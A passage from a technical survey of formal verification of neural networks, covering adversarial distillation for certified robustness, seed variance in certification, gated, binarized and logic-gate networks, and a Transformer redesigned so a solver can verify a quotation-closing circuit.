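Adversarial training minimises the loss at the worst input an attack finds, which is at most the true worst-case loss. Interval bound propagation (IBP) training minimises an upper bound on the true worst-case loss. It produces networks with tight interval bounds, but the extra constraint reduces accuracy. Recent methods combine the two losses.

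Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, take the adversarial part from a second network. Distillation trains a "student" network to reproduce the output of a "teacher". Their method, AD-CERT, works as follows:

1. Adversarial training produces the teacher, whose weights then stay fixed.
2. For each training image, an attack finds a perturbed version that misleads the student.
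3. One loss term compares the student's class probabilities on the perturbed image with the teacher's on the clean image.
4. A second term is the student's IBP loss.
5. The total is (1 − α) times the first term plus α times the second.

The ordinary adversarial loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so it has no finite optimum. Training the student to match the teacher's probabilities sets a finite target. If the teacher gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the ideal difference between the student's scores for them is ln 9, or about 2.2. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother to optimise.

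The teacher and student are both seven-layer convolutional ReLU networks, and α,β-CROWN computes the certificates. "Survives attack" is the share of images on which a standard set of attacks fails.

| Data and ε | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy | Student survives attack | Student certified | Best earlier ReLU result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47% | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% | 98.52% |
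| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43% | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% | 93.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% | 64.60% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% | 35.52% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% | 27.88% |

For each teacher, α,β-CROWN failed to certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds per image. For the students, the share of images certified is within about three percentage points of the share that survives attack, which leaves few images undecided. But the students lose ordinary accuracy, which on CIFAR-10 drops by 9 percentage points at the smaller radius and 20 at the larger.

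AD-CERT improves on earlier methods by only 0.01 to 0.48 points. SortNet, which does not use ReLUs and limits how fast its outputs can change, certified 40.39% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and one of the competition networks described earlier had 66.04% at 2/255. Both results are slightly above AD-CERT's.

Melis and colleagues also retrained CC-DIST, an earlier distillation method, in their own software. AD-CERT certified 3.5 points more on average, while CC-DIST's ordinary accuracy was 1.7 points higher. But the retraining used the settings Melis and colleagues had chosen for AD-CERT. CC-DIST's certified share on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 was 59.80%, compared with 64.60% in its own publication, so most of the gap between the two methods there may come from the settings and the choice of teacher.

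Melis and colleagues tried values of the weight α from 0.05 down to 0.0005 on TinyImageNet. Ordinary accuracy rose as α fell. The certified share also rose at first, then collapsed once the IBP term was too weak to keep the bounds tight.

### How much the training seed matters

A training seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the initial weights. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small residual networks on MNIST and ten on a set of Mars images labelled by whether they contain frost. Within each group, the networks differed only in their seeds. They stopped each run once test accuracy reached 99.4% on MNIST or 84% on the Mars images. They then ran α,β-CROWN on 100 test images per network, with a limit of five minutes per image.

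| Data | ε | Mean certified share | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The standard deviation of test accuracy across these networks was only 0.057 points on MNIST and 0.198 on the Mars images, so accuracy is almost no help in predicting which of them a verifier can certify.

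The spread depends partly on the choice of ε. The mean certified share on MNIST falls by 59 points as ε rises from 0.006 to 0.008, or about 30 points for each 0.001. A standard deviation of 28.9 points therefore corresponds to a difference of about 0.001, or 14%, in the radius a network can withstand. That is still a real difference, but the spread would look much less extreme if measured by average certified radius. Some of the spread may also come from unfinished runs, since a network that is slow to verify gets a lower certified share even if it is equally robust.

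Le and Cao compare their standard deviations with the gains reported in eleven papers on certified robustness. The largest gain is 9.85 points, and none of the papers reported confidence intervals. The comparison is only suggestive, because Le and Cao used ordinary training and radii far below the usual 0.1 or 0.3 for MNIST. Networks with certified training may vary much less.

The concern does apply to AD-CERT's small gains, which Melis and colleagues report as single numbers. With ten seeds per method, a gain of 0.48 points would be clearly distinguishable from variation between seeds only if the standard deviation of that variation were below about 0.5 points.

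Le and Cao also object to choosing the seed with the best certified share. They split the 100 images into halves and checked whether networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. On MNIST the correlation was at least 0.966, while on the Mars images it fell as low as 0.311. I don't think this rules out choosing a seed. A certificate concerns one network, so a developer may train ten and deploy the best, provided they measure the reported figure on fresh images. The MNIST correlations suggest that the best network's advantage can carry over to new images. On the Mars images, where the networks often differed by only a few images in each half, much of the apparent advantage was probably chance.

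### Linear gates after adversarial training

The gates in a DLGN depend linearly on the input, so the limits used in a stability loss are exact at every depth. Such a loss would therefore penalise only gates that can switch. Rao and colleagues did not try this, but they measured how adversarial training alone affects the gates.

The gates of adversarially trained networks flipped less often under attack, and their boundaries were farther from the data. In a small experiment with two inputs, three layers of four gates and ε = 0.3, adversarial training moved the boundary lines away from the data points, more so in the deeper layers. In the MNIST networks, gates whose boundaries had a larger median distance from the data tended to flip less often. When Rao and colleagues disabled the gates with the largest median distances, the adversarially trained networks' ordinary accuracy and accuracy under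 attack both fell sharply, so these networks do rely on the distant gates.

They also measured how much the active paths of one class overlap with those of another. In networks that distinguish a 3 from an 8, attacking the images of one class multiplied this overlap by about five if the network had ordinary training, but didn't change it if the network had adversarial training. This fits the role of gates in a DLGN, where an attacker changes the output mainly by switching paths on and off.

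The accuracy figures show how much the layout matters:

| Data and network | Training | No attack | Attack with ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | Ordinary | 97.7% | 1.6% |
| MNIST, fully connected | Adversarial | 66.4% | 49.8% |
| MNIST, convolutional | Ordinary | 98.4% | 0.05% |
| MNIST, convolutional | Adversarial | 97.5% | 78.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | Ordinary | 88.6% | 3.7% |
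| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | Adversarial | 62.6% | 40.2% |

Adversarial training lowered the fully connected network's accuracy on unperturbed MNIST digits by 31 percentage points and the convolutional network's by less than one. The measurements of boundary distance come from the fully connected networks, so they describe gates in a classifier that gets a third of unperturbed digits wrong.

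These results suggest that adversarial training leaves fewer unstable gates and hence fewer 0/1 variables, which a verifier could check from the exact gate ranges. They do not certify any image, because a different attack might succeed where this 40-step one failed.

### Binarized networks

Binarized networks convert every hidden signal to 0 or 1. Training usually keeps a real-valued copy of each weight, rounds it for the forward pass, and updates the copy with the substitute gradients described earlier. After training, only the rounded weights remain.

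Such networks usually scale and shift each sum before applying the sign function. The scale and shift are fixed after training, so together with the sign function they act as a threshold on the sum. If the sum s is always even, as in the earlier example, a threshold of 3.7 means the unit is on for s ≥ 4 and off for s ≤ 2, so the encoding can drop the scaling and shifting.

Training can also make binarized units stable. Suppose a unit has s = 10 at the original input and is on whenever s ≥ 0. Each incoming signal that flips changes s by 2, so the unit is stable if at most five of its incoming signals are unstable. Zero weights help by reducing the number of signals that can affect a sum.

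Because each signal carries a single bit, a binarized network is usually less accurate than an ordinary one with the same layout, especially on harder images. It can still be slow to verify because its linear relaxation is weak.

### Logic-gate networks

A logic-gate network has no weights or sums in its hidden layers. Each unit applies one of the 16 two-input Boolean functions, such as AND or XOR, to two bits. The wiring is random and fixed, so training only selects the functions. During training each unit is a weighted mixture of all 16, and afterwards it becomes a single gate. Each class has a block of output bits, and the network predicts the class whose block has the most ones.

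Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, encode such networks for a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values satisfying a list of clauses. An AND gate with inputs a and b and output y needs three clauses:

- not y, or a
- not y, or b
- y, or not a, or not b

The first two clauses force both inputs to be true when the output is true, and the third forces the output to be true when both inputs are. To compare class scores, the encoding sorts each block of output bits with a fixed circuit of additional gates. For example, the outputs 0, 1, 1 become 1, 1, 0, so the second sorted bit is true exactly when the block contains at least two ones. The encoding also includes the rule for ties. No step involves real numbers, so the proof avoids the rounding problems of the previous sections, as long as the deployed program uses the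 same gates.

Kresse and colleagues verify global properties, which cover all pairs of similar inputs. The encoding therefore contains two copies of the network, and the solver searches for two similar inputs that the network classifies differently. Such pairs are unavoidable near class boundaries, so the property applies only if the network is confident on one of the two inputs. Confidence is the winning score divided by the sum of all scores, so if two classes score 60 and 40, it is 0.6.

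For robustness, two inputs are similar if their categorical features match and each numerical feature differs by at most ε steps on a scale of up to 20. For fairness, the two inputs differ only in a sensitive attribute such as gender or ethnicity. Kresse and colleagues search for the lowest confidence above which robustness or fairness always holds.

They used five datasets of personal records:

| Dataset | Records | Features | Classes |
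|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 16 | 2 |
| Law School | 21,982 | 9 | 2 |
| Adult (income) | 46,033 | 7 | 2 |
| COMPAS (criminal risk) | 60,798 | 8 | 3 |
| Adult, five income bands | 195,665 | 7 | 5 |

The networks had three layers of 50 to 300 gates, and Kresse and colleagues trained each size with five random seeds. For gender and ethnicity, the solver found the confidence threshold for every network within eight hours, except on German Credit with more than 100 gates per layer. More classes generally made verification faster. Each fairness query took less than ten seconds on two networks they examined in detail. One of these, a German Credit network with 50 gates per layer, never changed its predicted class when only the person's age changed, at any confidence level.

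A guarantee over all inputs is much stronger than a certificate for one image, and it is feasible for these networks. But the largest network has only 900 gates, and the inputs have at most 16 features. The solver ran out of time on German Credit, the dataset with the fewest records and the most features, which suggests that images would be difficult. A local robustness query would be easier, since it fixes one of the two inputs and needs only one copy of the network.

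### A Transformer rebuilt for verification

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) modifies a Transformer so that a solver can check a circuit within it. A circuit consists of a few of the network's components and the connections, or edges, between them, with all other contributions set to zero. The main task is to close a quotation with the right mark, so the circuit's decision depends on whether the single or double quotation mark has the higher score.

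Somani makes four replacements.

Sparsemax can replace softmax in attention. It turns the scores into weights by finding the closest list of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. For scores of 1, 0.2 and −0.5, it subtracts 0.1 from each and replaces negative results with zero, giving weights of 0.9, 0.1 and 0. Softmax would give all three a positive weight. Sparsemax is piecewise linear, so the only choice an exact encoding has to represent is which weights are non-zero.

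Somani trains with LeakyReLU, a piecewise-linear activation, instead of GELU from the start. This avoids the problem seen in the λ-GELU experiments, where replacing the activation after training damaged GPT-2.

**Fixed scales for layer normalisation.** Layer normalisation divides each signal vector by its standard deviation, which varies with the input. Somani starts from a trained model and, as training continues, replaces its 25 normalisation steps one at a time with multiplication by a fixed number. These numbers can then be merged into the weights of the next layer.

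Somani replaces selected attention heads with short programs that choose positions based on the tokens and their order. For a given prompt the choice is constant, so the head needs no products of varying signals and is linear.

The first three changes had the following effect on a model the size of GPT-2 small, measured by its loss on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
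| Unmodified design | 3.1340 |
| Sparsemax | 3.1973 |
| Sparsemax and LeakyReLU | 3.1969 |
| The same, without normalisation | 3.2056 |

Removing normalisation, using sparsemax and using LeakyReLU together raised the loss by 0.0716, which increases perplexity by about 7%, from 23.0 to 24.7. Sparsemax accounts for most of the increase and LeakyReLU for none of it. Removing normalisation raised the loss by only 0.0087, but that compares two models that already use sparsemax.

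### What the replacements save

Somani measured the size of the encoding, in assertions per edge of the circuit, on a much smaller model with about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. An assertion is a single statement given to an SMT solver.

| Quote-closing circuit | Assertions per edge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Piecewise-linear normalisation | 113,000 | Robustness undecided |
| No normalisation | 66,000 | All properties verified |
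| No normalisation, programs for attention heads | 31,000 | All properties verified |

The first row already uses BandNorm, a piecewise-linear substitute for layer normalisation, so the drop to 66,000 comes from removing BandNorm. The first two circuits have the same five edges. Somani extracted the third separately after retraining, so its figure may be lower partly because the circuit is different.

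BandNorm also caused proofs to fail. In a retrained model, small perturbations could move 64 of the 128 inputs for each task onto a different linear piece, and the verifier, which analyses one piece at a time, returned "unknown", although nobody found a changed decision. For a model without normalisation, the verifier proved robustness at all four radii tested.

Installing the programs was harder than encoding them. After ordinary retraining, the small model gave the right answers even with the programs removed, because other components had learned to do the task. A certificate for a circuit built around such a program would have applied to a mechanism the model no longer depended on.

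On the GPT-2-sized model, Somani therefore froze everything except the weights that carry a program's output into the rest of the network. Removing the programs then removes everything the retraining changed, so retraining cannot create a new way to bypass them. The model already had one, since it still chose correctly on 1,256 of 1,280 prompts without the two selected heads.

### What the Transformer proof covers

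The final circuit has three edges. They lead from the token embeddings to the first feed-forward layer, from there to one program head, and from the head to the scores. The verifier proved four properties:

- On each of 1,280 listed prompts, the circuit chooses the correct quotation mark.
- Changes to the prompt that Somani declares irrelevant to the task leave the choice the same, within that list.
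- Deleting any one edge changes the choice on 640 of the prompts.
- Changing each entry of the vector that enters the final linear layer by up to 0.01 never changes the choice.

The last property needs no search. If w is the difference between the two marks' weights in the final layer, the perturbation can lower the margin by at most ε‖w‖₁, the same formula as for a linear gate. The smallest radius this bound gives over all the prompts is 0.0151.

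The whole verification took 67 seconds, with no measurable time in the solver. For each prompt, every attention choice is fixed and every LeakyReLU input has a known sign, so the circuit reduces to arithmetic with exact fractions. LeakyReLU helps because a program can evaluate it exactly, which it cannot do for GELU. But no unit is unstable, so the result gives little evidence of how a solver would perform on a model of this size with many undecided pieces.

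The certificate is also much weaker than the robustness claim used elsewhere. The perturbation is applied to an internal vector after all the non-linear operations, and replacing a single word in the prompt could move that vector by much more than 0.01. Somani keeps one counterexample from outside the list, a short synthetic prompt on which the circuit fails. The certificate also applies only to the modified network, whose perplexity rose further to 25.6 after the programs were inserted, and not to the original GPT-2.

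Attempts to find an exact circuit rather than build one mostly failed. A 17-edge circuit for quotations was right on 511 of 512 new prompts. For a similar task with brackets, the only circuit that got all 512 right had 340 edges and kept all 144 attention heads. Somani concludes that at this scale "we must build the object we can verify". The evidence comes from one task in one model, but it is consistent with the results for the image networks above, where it was practical to certify the students trained for certification but practically impossible to certify the adversarially trained teachers.

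### Structures compared

The drops in accuracy in this table were measured on different tasks and against different baselines, so they can't be used to rank the structures. The last column gives the largest example from the studies discussed here.

| Structure | What the 0/1 variables decide | Cost in accuracy | Largest size verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with stability loss | The piece of each unstable ReLU | 0.3 points on MNIST at ε = 0.1; 10 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Four convolutional and two fully connected hidden layers, CIFAR-10 |
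| ReLU with certified training (AD-CERT) | The piece of each unstable ReLU | 9 to 20 points on CIFAR-10, compared with the teacher | Seven-layer convolutional network, TinyImageNet |
| DLGN | The state of each unstable gate | 6.6 points on CIFAR-10 with a VGG layout, before any robust training | No published exact verification |
| Binarized network | The sign of each unstable hidden unit | Usually a loss, larger on harder images | Hidden layers of 500, 300, 200 and 100 units, MNIST |
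| Logic-gate network | Every input bit and gate output | Competitive on personal records, according to Kresse and colleagues | Three layers of 300 gates, global fairness |
| Modified Transformer | LeakyReLU pieces and non-zero sparsemax weights; nothing left to decide in the final circuit | Perplexity up from 23.0 to 25.6 | Three-edge circuit in a GPT-2-sized model, 1,280 prompts |
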